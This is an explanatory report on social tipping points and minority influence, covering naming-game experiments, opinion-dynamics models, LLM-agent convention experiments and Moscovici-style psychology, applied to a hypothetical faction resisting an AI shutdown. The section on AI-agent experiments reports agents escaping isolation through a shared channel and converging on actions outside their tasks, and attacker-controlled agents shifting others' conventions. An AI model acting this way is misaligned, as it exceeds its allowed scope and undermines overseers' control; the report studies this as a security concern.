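The threshold also depends on which name players prefer. Centola and colleagues find that a minority of less than 10 percent is enough when the new name pays twice as much as the old one. They also simulated players who favour the old name, and they describe the increase in the threshold as marginal. The simplified calculation suggests that this is true only of mild preferences. A preference just strong enough to settle ties raises the threshold from 24 to about 29 percent, but the threshold rises to about 43 percent if the old name pays twice as much as the new one.

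### How strong is the evidence?

The researchers controlled the size of each minority, but they had only ten groups to compare. Each group counts as one observation because its players influenced one another. Five successes out of five are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 45 percent, by the same calculation that applies to five successful protest campaigns in a row.

The break between failure and success was also cleaner than the model predicts. Chance has a large effect in groups of about 24 people playing for 45 rounds, and the simulations by Centola and colleagues put the threshold for short games anywhere from 20 to 30 percent. In a repeat of the experiment, a 21 percent minority might well win, or a 27 percent minority lose, without contradicting the theory.

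Centola and colleagues predicted a threshold of about 25 percent before they had the new results, using a memory length, M, estimated from the 2015 naming games. The model curve they compared with the results used an M fitted to the new players, which could make the comparison circular. This is less serious because the fitted value was similar to the earlier estimate.

The individual choices are weaker evidence for the value of M. The supplement describes 12 as a lower bound and reports the same 80 percent accuracy for memories longer than 10. That accuracy is also easy to reach, because in a group where the old name survives, always predicting the old name would also be right most of the time. If players remembered 20 partners, the simplified calculation would put the threshold at about 29 percent. The main evidence against a memory that long is that minorities of 25 to 27 percent won.

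A memory length estimated from this game also may not apply elsewhere. In the accepted manuscript, Centola and colleagues wrote that they had no reason to think their players had longer or shorter memories than the general population, but they had compared these players only with those in earlier naming games. A name for a stranger's face, learned earlier in the same session, is easy to give up after a few mismatches. Someone who has shaken hands for thirty years would probably need more than a dozen encounters with people who bow before switching to bowing.

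### What the game leaves out

Centola and colleagues wrote that 25 percent "is not expected to be a universal value" and that further work would have to show where their findings apply. But Sloane, in the University of Pennsylvania press release *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*, wrote that the figure applies to any type of movement. She also wrote that the researchers doubled and tripled the payments for sticking with the established behaviour. According to the supplement, only simulated players had a preference for the established behaviour, and the real players earned the same 10 cents for matching on either name.

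*Social tipping points are probably overrated* (Özden, 2024) gives examples of how the 25 percent figure spread to newspapers and campaigners. The environmental journalist George Monbiot, for instance, cited a threshold of roughly 25 percent when he argued that a social tipping point is the best hope for systemic change.

Özden's main objection is that nobody cares what a stranger in a photograph is called. Eating meat and flying on holiday are part of people's traditions and their idea of a good life, so a committed quarter of the population would find them much harder to change. He adds that the experimenters paid people to agree, while many social causes ask their supporters to pay more, for example for an electric car. This second objection is a fairer criticism of the publicity than of the experiment, because people gain by matching one another on real conventions, and a game about conventions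 has to include that gain. The payments become a problem when campaigners apply the result to disputes in which people gain nothing by agreeing with the other side.

Unlike many real activists, the confederates also never got bored, compromised or lost heart, and they all began promoting the same alternative at the same time. Centola told Scientific American that real movements often falter just short of the threshold because their members see little progress and cannot tell how close they are.

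Players also didn't know that there were confederates. A player who met "Mary" four times in a row could not tell whether tastes were changing or a few people were pushing the name on purpose. Political factions are usually visible. If everyone in an office knows that the same five colleagues are behind every request to let an AI system approve expenses, the others can discount those requests instead of treating them as a sign of what most people want.

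When Scientific American asked Centola whether bots could take the place of committed people, he said they could, in a space where others cannot tell the difference. A handful of people with many automated accounts might therefore look like a quarter of a discussion forum and post constantly. They might change what members consider normal to say about AI, but a government or company deciding on a shutdown does not have to follow the forum's norms.

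Finally, the minority in the game had no organised opponents. The other players used the old name only because their partners did, whereas some real opponents would refuse to switch under any circumstances. If a quarter of the group were committed to the old name, the threshold for the minority promoting the new name would rise only slightly, to about 29 percent by the simplified calculation. But if more than half were committed to the old name, no minority could tip the group, however persistent. A faction defending an AI system that most people firmly want to shut down would be in that position.

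### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

Nobody appears to have published an exact replication of the 2018 study. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, a 2024 paper on a naming game played by language models, still cites it as the experimental support for a 25 percent threshold. The paper also cites real-world estimates that range from 0.3 to 40 percent.

The closest test with people is by Ye, Zino and colleagues (2021), in *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking*. They asked 148 people, in 20 groups, to imagine they were on a company board choosing between two products, Eta and Tao. Each group had 12 members, of whom two, three or four (17, 25 or 33 percent) were committed bots. Once everyone else had settled on one product, all the bots switched to the other and stayed there. The bots' choice took over in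 16 of the 20 groups.

This supports the general finding that a stubborn minority can overturn a convention, but the rules gave the minority a large advantage. The players earned a bonus only if the whole board agreed within 24 rounds, and the bonus shrank with every round. Since the bots would never change their choice, the group could agree only on their product. A player who realised this had a financial reason to give in quickly, even if only the bots backed that product. Players could also see how the whole group had voted, whereas Centola's players saw one partner at a time.

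Even with this advantage, a quarter was not always enough. Ye and colleagues highlight three groups with 25 percent bots to show how widely the results varied. The new choice spread quickly in one, after a long delay in another, and not at all in the third. They then built a model in which people tend to stick with their last choice but also follow trends. In it, the new choice always spreads within a reasonable time if more than 25 percent are committed, and never does if fewer than 19 percent are. Between those figures, the outcome depends on how many of the others are willing to try something new before it is popular.

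Real minorities are harder to predict than bots. In *Enhancing the Cohesion and Influence of Minority Opinions Through Clustering*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) criticise experiments in which the minority is told never to change its mind. They asked 456 students in China for their views on three contested subjects, including the causes of the trade war between China and the United States. In each group of about 28, they identified a minority of about 25 percent, the seven members whose opinions were furthest from the rest. They did not tell these seven what to say or pay anyone more for agreeing.

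Over three rounds of seeing one another's answers, the minority and the majority usually moved closer together, and the minority generally moved further. When Wu and colleagues showed minority members more answers from people who shared their view, the minority moved less and the majority moved further towards it. A quarter of a group that merely holds an unusual opinion therefore has much less influence than a quarter that has committed itself in advance, although contact among those who share the opinion makes up some of the difference.

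## Why do other studies put the tipping point anywhere from a few percent to a majority?

Estimates of the tipping point vary mainly because researchers assume, or measure, different rules for how people change their minds. If people drop an opinion after hearing a rival one twice in a row, a committed minority of about 10 percent can win over everyone. If they rely on long experience, the minority may need to be close to half of the group. Most of these studies also leave out a committed opposition, which political disputes usually have.

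### Where the 10 percent figure comes from

In *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (2011), Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues analysed a naming game with two opinions, A and B. Everyone starts with B except a committed share p of the group, who hold A and never change. At each step, a random speaker voices an opinion to a random listener. If the listener doesn't hold that opinion yet, they add it and now hold both. If they already hold it, both people keep only that opinion. A speaker who holds both is equally likely to voice either.

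Let n_A, n_B and n_AB be the shares of the group who are uncommitted and hold only A, only B, or both. In a very large group where anyone can meet anyone, these shares change at the rates

dn_A/dt = −n_A n_B + n_AB² + n_A n_AB + (3/2) p n_AB

dn_B/dt = −n_A n_B + n_AB² + n_B n_AB − p n_B.

Each term represents one kind of meeting. The term n_A n_B covers people who hold one opinion, hear the other and become undecided. The term n_AB² covers two undecided people who meet and settle on whichever opinion the speaker voices. The last terms cover meetings with the committed minority, whose members make people who hold only B undecided and convert undecided people to A, but never change their own opinion.

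B can survive only if the equations have a steady state in which some people still hold it. Let z be the share of the group that holds B, alone or along with A. Setting both rates to zero and solving for p gives

p = 2(1 − z)(z² + z − 1) / (1 + z).

The right-hand side peaks at 0.0979, when z is about 0.81. A committed minority above 9.79 percent therefore leaves only one steady state, in which everyone holds A. Just below that threshold, 65 percent of the group still hold B alone, so B's collapse is sudden.

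In a finite group the minority always wins eventually, because a long enough run of lucky meetings will convert everyone. How long this takes depends on whether the minority is above the threshold. Below it, the wait grows exponentially with the size of the group, so each additional hundred people multiply the wait by the same factor. Above it, the wait grows with the logarithm of the group's size, so a group of a million takes only about twice as long as a group of a thousand.

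*Minority Rules* (2011), a press release from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, quotes Boleslaw Szymanski, one of the researchers, who says a committed minority below 10 percent would need a time comparable to the age of the universe to win over the majority. He also sees a similar process in the uprisings then under way in Tunisia and Egypt. The paper suggests the American civil rights movement as an example, dating it to soon after the Black share of the population passed 10 percent. This parallel is weak because that share had been above 10 percent in every census from 1790 to 1910, and belonging to a population is not the same as being committed to a cause.

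The threshold is so much lower than 25 percent because people in this model change their minds very easily. Someone who has held B for years gives it up after hearing A twice in a row. In the model that fits the 2018 experiment, people go by their last 12 partners, and a few chance meetings rarely outweigh the rest. Xie and colleagues say that their model suits opinions that people lose little by changing, or that they change without deliberating.

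### How people change their minds

The simplified calculation for the 2018 experiment helps to compare rules. Each rule has its own f(x), the chance that an uncommitted person chooses an option when a share x of the group is using it.

| What people go by | Committed share needed to tip the group |
|---|---|
| The choice of one person picked at random | Any share above zero |
| The last two or so opinions heard (the model by Xie and colleagues) | 10 percent |
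| The majority among the last 12 partners | 24 percent |
| Exact knowledge of what the whole group does | 50 percent |

The top row describes the voter model, in which people copy someone else, so f(x) = x. Use of the new option then holds steady only when everyone has switched. *Breaking coexistence* (2025) confirms that in this model any fixed share of committed people, however small, brings an infinitely large population to agreement if they all back the same option.

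Some thresholds measure how many people must hold an opinion at the start, rather than how many must be committed to it. In a model by the physicist Serge Galam, which *Ratio-Dependent Contrarian Activation in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) describes, people talk in small groups and everyone adopts the local majority's view. Nobody is committed, and an opinion's tipping point is a starting share of 50 percent. The tipping point shifts if people talk in fours and an evenly split group always settles on the opinion that fits a shared prejudice. By a short calculation, the favoured opinion then wins from a starting share of just over 23 percent, and its rival needs 77 percent. A preference for the status quo could help the defenders of an AI system in this way, but only among people who would go along with their local majority.

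*Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) compared several conditions across 21,600 simulations and found that movement can lower the threshold the most. The simulations placed people on a grid or in a network with some long-distance links. Ordinary people stayed put and adopted whichever convention was more common among their neighbours, counting what they remembered of earlier steps. Committed people could swap places with a neighbour. If they never moved, they needed to make up about 25 percent of the population, but with even slight movement they needed only roughly a tenth as many. A longer memory raised the threshold, while population size and the choice between grid and network made little difference.

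The result also depends on how long the researchers let the process run. Groups that had more time tipped with fewer committed people, and in most set-ups the minority always won eventually. This is partly because, in many such models, nobody can convert the committed, so the only state the group can never leave is the one in which everyone has joined them. But Niu, Doyle and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of variable commitment in the Naming Game on consensus formation*, found that the critical share changes when commitment can weaken or grow.

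The tipping point also depends on who the committed people are. *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (Mistry, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) modelled a population in which some people communicate much more than others. A minority of very active communicators could be about a tenth of the size of a randomly chosen one and still succeed. Partisan divisions in the model also made an existing consensus harder to overturn.

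The tipping point also depends heavily on the strength of the existing consensus. In simulations from *Role of Committed Minorities in Times of Crisis* (2012), a small committed minority has negligible influence while people imitate one another strongly. When imitation weakens in a crisis, the same minority can convert the whole network.

### When change is costly

People who switch to a new norm early are at a disadvantage because most of the people they meet still follow the old one. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* points out that this disadvantage can keep a norm in place even when people share reasons to abandon it.

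Adding a cost to the coordination game that Ye and Zino describe shows the effect. If each mismatch costs c instead of earning nothing, and α is again the new option's advantage, switching pays once the share x who use the new option is large enough:

x > (1 + c) / (2 + α + 2c).

For an option twice as good as the old one (α = 1), the threshold rises from a third to 40 percent when the penalty for a mismatch equals the payoff from matching on the old option, and it approaches 50 percent as the penalty grows. A large penalty therefore cancels most of the better option's advantage.

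Andreoni and colleagues (2021) tested this kind of reasoning in the laboratory. They gradually changed players' preferences in favour of a new option, so that each player weighed its benefits against the penalty for differing from the others. A threshold model correctly predicted in 96 percent of cases whether a group would abandon its old norm. Many groups kept a norm that had become bad for them. This happened even when players could set the penalty themselves, because they set it too high.

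### When an option becomes a badge

An option that signals political loyalty is much harder to dislodge. In *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention*, Ehret, Constantino and colleagues ran an experiment around the 2020 American elections in which players earned money by matching each other's choices. Once a group had settled on one option, the researchers changed the payoffs so that half its members did better with the other. The options had neutral labels in some groups and partisan images in others, but the images didn't affect earnings.

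Groups with neutral labels moved quickly to the new option, but groups with partisan images got stuck in a disagreement that cost their members money. *Group identities make social tipping unreliable* explains that the researchers chose a strong intervention to be on the safe side, changing the payoffs of 50 percent of the group. Those people had an incentive to switch but were not committed like Centola's confederates, so the result does not show that the threshold is above 50 percent. It does show that a strong intervention can fail when people associate the options with political camps.

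### When people meet in groups

Most tipping models have people interact in pairs, but many opinions form in meetings, families and group chats. Iacopini and colleagues extended the naming game to groups in *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2021). One person says a name to the rest of the group. Under a unanimity rule, the group can agree on the name only if every member already knows it, and then does so with probability β.

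A small minority can take over the whole population when β is intermediate. When agreement is rare, both names stay in use, and when it is almost automatic, the minority fails. A likely reason is that quick agreement among users of the old name wipes out the new one before enough people have learned it. People who are somewhat slow to settle keep the new name in mind for longer, which gives a persistent minority time to spread it. *Hyper-cores promote localization and efficient seeding in higher-order processes* reproduces this pattern with data on real groups, including people who emailed one another and members of Congress who sponsored the same bills.

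### When the other side is committed too

In most political conflicts, a committed minority faces equally determined opponents. *Evolution of opinions on social networks* (Xie, Emenheiser and colleagues, 2011) adds a second committed group to the 10 percent model, a share p_B who never give up the old opinion B. Complete agreement is then impossible, so the question is which opinion most uncommitted people hold.

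Solving the model's equations gives the share that must be committed to A to overturn a majority for B.

| Committed to B | Committed share A needs | Lead A needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 9.8 percent | 9.8 points |
| 5 percent | 11.1 percent | 6.1 points |
| 10 percent | 12.9 percent | 2.9 points |
| 15 percent | 15.3 percent | 0.3 points |
| 16.2 percent | 16.2 percent | None |

The more committed supporters B has, the more A needs, but the smaller A's lead has to be. The two groups keep many of the others undecided, and a slight advantage is then enough to sway them. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated network of 200 people who had about six contacts each. With 10 percent committed to each side, B still had a majority after 2,500 steps. When they raised A's share to 12.5 percent, the majority switched to A within 250 steps. That share is slightly below the threshold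 in the table, because thresholds tend to be lower when each person has only a few contacts.

There is no tipping point once either side exceeds 16.2 percent (exactly, √10 − 3). Beyond that, additional supporters bring only gradual gains, and the group ends up in the same state whatever opinions people started with. For instance, if 5 percent are committed to A and 30 percent to B, the equations leave about 3 percent of the group undecided and less than half a percent converted to A, even if everyone else started out in favour of A.

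The result is less one-sided in the voter model, where people copy one another at random. Xie and colleagues cite earlier work showing that opinions in that model divide on average in proportion to the sizes of the two committed groups. A committed 3 percent would hold about a quarter of the population against a committed 9 percent, and three quarters against 1 percent. The relative size of the committed groups is also decisive in other models. *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions* (2024) cites several papers in which equal committed groups prevent consensus and unequal ones lead to consensus on the larger group's opinion. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review, likewise finds that with enough committed people, most of the others side with the larger group.

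For a pro-AI faction, the important number is therefore how many of its opponents would hold out. A poll in which 70 percent of the public oppose an AI system doesn't measure this. If most of them opposed it only mildly and just 1 percent would hold out under constant pressure, a committed 3 percent would have the advantage in these models. But people who believe that a system threatens their job or their life are unlikely to oppose it only mildly, so the number of committed opponents would grow as the harm became more visible.

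### Experiments with groups of AI agents

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli ran naming games among 24 or 48 copies of the same language model. Each agent's prompt contained the rules, the points for matching or failing to match, and the results of its last few rounds. Once all the agents had settled on one of two names, the researchers added committed agents that always gave the other.

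The threshold ranged from 2 percent, or one agent in a group of 48, for Meta's Llama 3 to 67 percent for the older Llama 2. Much of this variation depended on which name the committed agents were trying to replace. Agents tended to settle on one of the two names more often than the other, and it took a larger minority to move a group off this stronger name. Groups of Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker name even without committed agents.

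An agent tested alone might not show this preference. With no history, Llama 3.1 chose the stronger name 50.8 percent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By the third round it chose that name 56 percent of the time, because its response to equivalent histories depended on which name had done well. Later rounds reinforced the difference.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, measured the threshold in both directions for every pair in a set of eight names, all words for emotions. They fed the choices of four small open-weight models into a mathematical model of large populations. In one DeepSeek population, a committed 3 percent could move the group from one name to another, but the reverse change took more than 63 percent. The thresholds for another pair were closer, at 21 and 29 percent. Some changes happened spontaneously, and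 no committed group of any size could reverse them.

Replacing one name with another sometimes took a smaller committed minority if the group adopted a third name in between. Suppose that moving a group from A to B takes 40 percent, while moving it from A to C takes 10 percent and from C to B takes 15. Going through C then takes no more than 15 percent at either stage. Flint and colleagues found such shortcuts, including some to names that no direct challenge could establish. They were rare, though. The two thresholds added up to less than the direct one in fewer than 10 percent of routes through one intermediate name.

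A committed group could also succeed with fewer members by changing its demand partway through. In one case with three names, a group that pushed directly for its target name needed 17 percent of the population. A group of 14 percent succeeded by briefly promoting a third name and then switching to its target. If it switched too early, the old name survived, and if it waited too long, the third name took over.

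These experiments point to a security problem for AI agents. A developer can't tell how stable a shared practice is by testing one agent alone, or by checking that the practice survives one kind of challenge. A few agents under an attacker's control might change the message format that the others use or the source they trust. Agents can also develop conventions that nobody planned. Flint and colleagues cite a case in which agents meant to run in isolation found a shared channel, developed conventions within hours, and within days converged on actions outside their assigned tasks. Neither experiment tested whether a few agents could lead others to resist a shutdown.

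The experiments provide little evidence about human societies, and Ashery and colleagues explicitly do not treat the models as stand-ins for people. Every agent in a group was a copy of the same model, so they shared the same quirks. The agents remembered only three to five rounds and had no stake in which name won. The 3 percent in the DeepSeek result is unrelated to the 3.5 percent in research on protests.

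### When people care which option wins

Unlike the players in most of these games, people in a political dispute usually care which option wins. Suppose that matching a partner is worth 1, but that a player also gains D from choosing the old option, whatever anyone else does. The new option then pays only if

x > (1 + D) / 2.

If D is 0.5, the player switches only when three quarters of the people they meet already use the new option. If D is 1 or more, the player never switches, even when everyone else has. D is that high for a person who expects to lose their livelihood to an AI system.

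The harm a practice does is not always a good guide to whether it is a convention or a conflict of interest. Ye and Zino cite footbinding in China. Families bound their daughters' feet, painfully and for years, because women with unbound feet had worse marriage prospects. The government began trying to end the practice in 1665, but it lasted into the twentieth century and then disappeared within about 30 years. Each family's reason for continuing depended on what other families did, so the practice could collapse once enough families stopped.

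Other practices that look like conventions may not be. If families practised female genital cutting only because others did, nearly everyone in a community should do it, or nearly no one. But in a survey of 45 communities, the rates did not split this way. Families apparently had reasons of their own, which a committed minority could not remove just by setting an example.

A useful test of whether a behaviour is a convention is whether people would change it if everyone around them did. What people are willing to say in public is often a convention in this sense. Someone who thinks an AI companion deserves legal protection may keep quiet at work for fear of ridicule. If several colleagues say it openly, speaking up becomes easier, and critics of AI may start to keep quiet instead. Vocabulary works in a similar way, such as whether people speak of switching a system off or killing it. Technical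 standards are partly conventions too, since firms gain by using the same system as their suppliers and customers.

People don't take sides on shutting down a dangerous AI system mainly to match others. Those who fear the system want it off even if everyone they know disagrees, and those whose income depends on it want it on. A law to compensate people who lose from a shutdown would divide them in the same way. Conventions about what is acceptable to say can affect how openly each side argues, but a voter in a secret ballot doesn't have to vote as others do.

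## Can a consistent minority change what the majority thinks?

A consistent minority can make some people privately less sure of the majority's view, and it can encourage people who already agree with the minority to speak up. It rarely gets the majority to reverse its public position quickly. People are especially unlikely to agree openly with a minority they look down on, and they would probably look down on a faction defending an AI system that harms them.

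### The blue slides

The best-known experiment on this question is reported in *Influence of a Consistent Minority on the Responses of a Majority* (Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux, 1969). In each group of six, two confederates called blue slides green. The group had first taken a test showing that everyone had normal colour vision, so nobody could blame a strange answer on colour blindness.

Butera and colleagues report that the four real participants answered "green" 8.42 percent of the time when the confederates said it on every trial. When the confederates said it on only two thirds of the trials, the figure was 1.25 percent, not reliably different from the 0.25 percent in groups without confederates. There were 36 slides, according to the teaching notes *Moscovici et al. (1969)*, so 8.42 percent is about three slides per person.

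Afterwards, each participant took a test alone, naming colours that changed gradually from blue to green. Those who had heard the consistent minority began to say "green" sooner than people from the control groups, but those who had heard the inconsistent minority did not.

Moscovici and Lage (1976) repeated the experiment and added groups in which four confederates faced two participants. The table shows the share of participants' answers that were "green", which was 1.22 percent in groups without confederates.

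| Confederates | Always say "green" | Sometimes say "blue" |
|---|---|---|
| Minority (two against four) | 10.07 percent | 0.75 percent |
| Majority (four against two) | 40.16 percent | 12.07 percent |

People openly agreed with the consistent majority four times as often as with the consistent minority, but only the consistent minority changed where they privately drew the line between blue and green.

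A minority can be consistent without giving the same answer every time. In an experiment by Nemeth, Swedlund and Kanki (1974), some confederates called bright slides green and dim ones green-blue, or the other way round. They drew more "green" answers than confederates who said "green" every time, and participants thought them more confident, presumably because their answers followed a rule. A faction that applied one principle to different AI systems, and accepted that some should be shut down, might similarly be more persuasive than one that opposed every shutdown.

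These experiments are a narrow basis for conclusions about politics. The participants in 1969 were 172 women, according to tutor2u's study notes (2021), and they had no reason to care about the colour of a slide. Participants who answer aloud can also influence one another. Latané and Wolf (1981), in *The Social Impact of Majorities and Minorities*, raise this problem with a later colour experiment, because the minority becomes larger than the researchers intended as soon as one participant agrees with the confederates.

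### Why people might change in private

Moscovici's explanation for this private change, known as conversion theory, is that people think about different things when they disagree with a majority than when they disagree with a minority. Someone who disagrees with a majority worries about being the odd one out, and can relieve that discomfort by going along, without reconsidering the question. A minority can't apply that kind of pressure, and anyone who openly joins it becomes a deviant too. But if its members stay firm despite being treated as deviants, others start to wonder what the minority has noticed, and examine the subject itself.

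Personnaz and Guillon (1985) found some support for this account. They recorded discussions about abortion, played them back to the participants and asked what they had been thinking. As the discussion went on, people who faced a lone opponent increasingly focused their critical thoughts on the arguments, while people who faced three opponents increasingly focused theirs on their relationship with the others.

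A more ambitious test used afterimages. After looking at a blue slide, people see a yellow-orange patch on a white screen, and after a green slide they see a red-purple one. Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) reasoned that if a minority had changed how people saw a blue slide, the afterimage should move towards red-purple. They told participants that either 18.2 or 81.8 percent of earlier participants had seen green, and then had a confederate say "green" on every trial. The afterimage shifted only when green was the minority view.

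Other researchers could not confirm that this effect was specific to minorities. Doms and Van Avermaet (1980) found the shift with a majority as well, and Sorrentino, King and Leo (1980) found it only among participants who were suspicious of the experiment. Martin (1995) noticed that much of the light from the original slide was in the green part of the spectrum, so anyone who looked at it more closely might see more green. With a pure blue slide, the afterimage moved in the opposite direction. The most likely explanation is that a strange answer made people look more closely at the slide, whether it came from a minority or a majority.

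A dissenter can therefore prompt people to look again without controlling what they see. A closer look would help the defenders of an AI system if the evidence against it were weak, but would strengthen the case for shutting it down if the harm were plain.

### What one ally does

Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s show a larger effect of dissent, in people who already knew the right answer. Students said which of three lines was as long as a standard line. When they answered alone, they made almost no mistakes. When several confederates of the experimenter all gave the same wrong answer first, the students went along with them about a third of the time. Latané and Wolf report that a single partner who answered correctly cut this to 13 percent.

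Conformity also fell sharply when the dissenter gave a wrong answer different from the majority's, even one further from the truth. Asch concluded that conformity fell mainly because the majority was no longer unanimous, although later experiments only partly supported him.

An ally may also help people trust their own reading of a question. Wood, Pool and colleagues (1996), in *Self-Definition, Defensive Processing, and Influence*, describe an experiment by Allen and Wilder (1980). Participants read a statement whose speaker refuses to "go out of my way" for others if it means giving up some pleasure. Some participants learned that everyone else in a group agreed with the statement, and many of them decided that the phrase meant risking one's life, which made the group's view seem reasonable. Others, who had one supporter, still took the phrase to mean being inconvenienced, its ordinary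 meaning.

Moscovici's confederates asked people to say something their own eyes contradicted, while Asch's partner only made it easier for people to say what they could already see. A small faction should likewise have more success emboldening hidden sympathisers than converting opponents. The same effect can work against the faction. If the managers of an AI company all insist that a system is safe, one engineer who disagrees may free others to admit their doubts.

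### What 97 experiments found together

In 1994, Wendy Wood and others published a meta-analysis of 97 minority-influence experiments. They compared three measures of agreement: the views people stated to the minority on its issue, the views they stated in private, and their answers to a related question when they didn't notice the connection. For the related question, participants who had heard a minority blame companies for pollution might be asked how far they blame individuals. The table is based on the summary by Wood and colleagues.

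| Measure | Minority compared with no message | Minority compared with majority |
|---|---|---|
| The issue itself, in public | Small to moderate influence | Majority has more influence |
| The issue itself, in private | Small to moderate, much the same as in public | Majority has more influence |
| A related question, in private | Significantly more influence than on the issue itself | No difference |

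In psychology, "small" usually means a shift of about 0.2 standard deviations and "moderate" about 0.5. If Wood and her co-authors used the words this way, the average person who heard the minority agreed with it more strongly than 58 to 69 percent of people who had not heard it.

These results only partly fit conversion theory. If people had held back only because they feared others' reactions, they would have agreed with the minority much more in private than in public, but they didn't. Apparently they did not want to see themselves as agreeing with a deviant group. Majorities also influenced people's views on related questions as much as minorities did, so their effect went beyond public compliance. In four experiments by Mackie (1987), majorities produced private changes that lasted at least a week.

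The indirect effect might not help a faction much. Someone who hears a campaigner argue that an AI system has feelings might come to care more about the welfare of octopuses but still want the system shut down.

Conversion may be rare but lasting. Experiments by Martin, Hewstone and others suggest that attitudes changed by a minority resist counterarguments better, persist longer and predict behaviour more accurately than attitudes changed by a majority. According to Martin and Hewstone, minorities have this advantage mainly when people find a subject moderately important. If it hardly matters, people follow the majority without much thought, and if it matters a great deal, they examine both sides' arguments carefully.

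### One process or two?

Latané and Wolf argue that minorities and majorities influence people in the same way, and that majorities simply do it more strongly. In their theory, influence depends on the status and closeness of the people who express a view and on how many of them there are. Each additional person adds less than the one before:

I = sN^t

Here, I is the total influence, s is the influence of one person, N is the number of people and t is less than 1. Latané and Davis asked 1,008 people on a university campus to sign a questionnaire that already carried other people's signatures, and the best estimate of t was 0.38. In other experiments t was close to 0.5, so influence grew roughly with the square root of the number of people.

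Suppose someone with no opinion hears from 100 people. With t = 0.5 and s = 1, a unanimous group exerts a pressure of 10. If three of them dissent, the pressure falls to √97 − √3, or about 8.1. The three dissenters reduce the pressure by nearly a fifth, but the majority still exerts more than five times as much pressure as they do.

This rule seems to underestimate the effect of a single ally. Against a majority of eight, one ally should reduce the pressure by about 35 percent, but conformity in Asch's experiment fell by about 60 percent. The comparison is rough because conformity may not rise in proportion to pressure, but it fits Asch's view that unanimity has an effect of its own.

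The pooled experiments are also evidence against the view that majorities and minorities differ only in the strength of their influence. If that were the only difference, majorities should have had more influence on the related questions too. But Latané and Wolf do not claim to explain when a public change becomes a private one, and the failure of the afterimage test removed one of the main reasons to think that minorities influence people through a special process. Both accounts imply that few people will openly side with a faction of a few percent.

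### Dissent and better decisions

Charlan Nemeth argued that a minority can improve a group's thinking even when the minority is wrong. Nemeth and Wachtler (1983) asked people in groups of six to find which of six drawings contained a hidden figure. The figure was easy to spot in one drawing and harder to spot in two others. Either four or two members of each group were confederates, who chose the easy drawing and a difficult one, which in some groups did not contain the figure.

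Participants who faced a majority of confederates more often copied the majority's two answers. Those who faced a minority, whether it was right or wrong, more often found correct drawings that the confederates had not mentioned. They didn't give more new wrong answers, so they were not just guessing more freely.

Nemeth's explanation is that disagreeing with a majority is stressful and narrows people's attention to the majority's answer, while disagreeing with a minority is less stressful and leaves them free to consider other possibilities. If this holds outside the laboratory, even mistaken objections to an AI shutdown could help officials find a better way to carry it out, such as moving a hospital to another system first.

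### When people distrust the minority

A minority that holds firm can look dogmatic. In a series of experiments, Mugny (1982) gave participants texts from environmentalist, antimilitarist and xenophobic minorities. Some texts contained slogans that were "absolutely" in favour of an extreme position on every theme, while others were only "rather" in favour on some themes. Readers considered both kinds of minority equally consistent, but generally agreed more openly with the flexible one. A few other experiments found that a rigid minority can push people further away from its view.

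Mugny advises minorities to be uncompromising towards those in power but flexible with the public. A pro-AI faction could, for example, keep opposing a government's shutdown order while accepting that people harmed by the AI system deserve compensation.

A minority is also more persuasive if it seems unbiased, according to Simply Psychology's *Moscovici and Minority Influence in Psychology*. A nurse with no stake in a diagnostic system would defend it more credibly than the company that sells it.

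The audience's own interests also affect how closely it listens to a minority. Martin and Hewstone (2003) gave British participants arguments for legal euthanasia or for a single European currency. Participants paid closer attention to the minority's case on euthanasia, which did not threaten them personally, but to the majority's case on the currency, which they expected to be bad for them. People who believe an AI system endangers them have a personal interest at stake, so its defenders may not get the close hearing that minorities receive on other subjects.

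A minority can lose all its influence when people have a ready explanation for why it is wrong. In an experiment based on Asch's line task, Mugny (1984) found that a minority changed participants' judgements on an indirect measure. When he told participants that the task involved optical illusions, the minority had no effect, while the majority changed both what people said and what they privately judged. People who believed that a chatbot had manipulated its defenders would have a similar reason to ignore them.

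Researchers disagree about whether a minority has more influence when it belongs to the group it wants to persuade. David and Turner (1996) found that people were privately influenced by minorities they saw as part of their own group and rejected those they saw as outsiders. But Pérez and Mugny (1985) found that pupils at a Spanish girls' school were more influenced by an outside minority in favour of legal abortion than by one from their own group. Butera and colleagues suggest that belonging to the group helps a minority when people risk little by agreeing with it, and hurts it when agreeing would threaten their self-image.

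The psychologist William Crano describes a "leniency contract", under which a group hears out its own dissenters as long as they do not threaten the group's existence. People who thought an AI system was acting against humanity would probably see its human defenders as breaking that contract. They might treat the defenders as traitors, and agreeing with a traitor is more threatening than agreeing with an ordinary outsider.

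Stigma reduced open agreement with minorities in the pooled experiments. When researchers presented the minority as an unusual social group, such as gay students or a feminist organisation, participants agreed with it less on the issue itself than on related questions. This gap did not appear when researchers described the minority only as a percentage, such as the 18 percent who hold a view.

People may even retreat from their own opinion if a group they despise shares it. Wood and colleagues told some students that the Ku Klux Klan agreed that anyone who works hard has a good chance of success. They told others that a group called the Radical Lesbian Feminists opposed considering employees' sex in promotions. Most students already held these views. Students who strongly defined themselves against the group moved away from its position by an average of 1.42 points on an 11-point scale if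 they answered questions about what the statement meant before giving their opinion, but hardly moved if they gave their opinion first.

The students seem to have reinterpreted the question. For example, "considering" an employee's sex could mean discriminating against women, or only recognising that some jobs require physical strength, and the second meaning made it easier to disagree with the feminists. The evidence is modest, because the key comparison barely reached statistical significance and students who read about the Klan did not change their views on average. Still, it suggests that a despised faction could make arguments it shares with others less persuasive. People might be less willing to listen to an engineer who warns that an overnight shutdown would endanger patients if the faction had made the same argument.

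### Slow change and quick decisions

Moscovici expected social change to take time. A few people would change their minds privately, some of them would cautiously tell others, and eventually enough would say so openly to create a new norm. Prislin (2022), in *Minority Influence: An Agenda for Study of Social Change*, counts 238 studies of minority influence up to 2011 and another 33 by the end of 2020. She finds that they mainly examined individual thinking and attitudes rather than social change.

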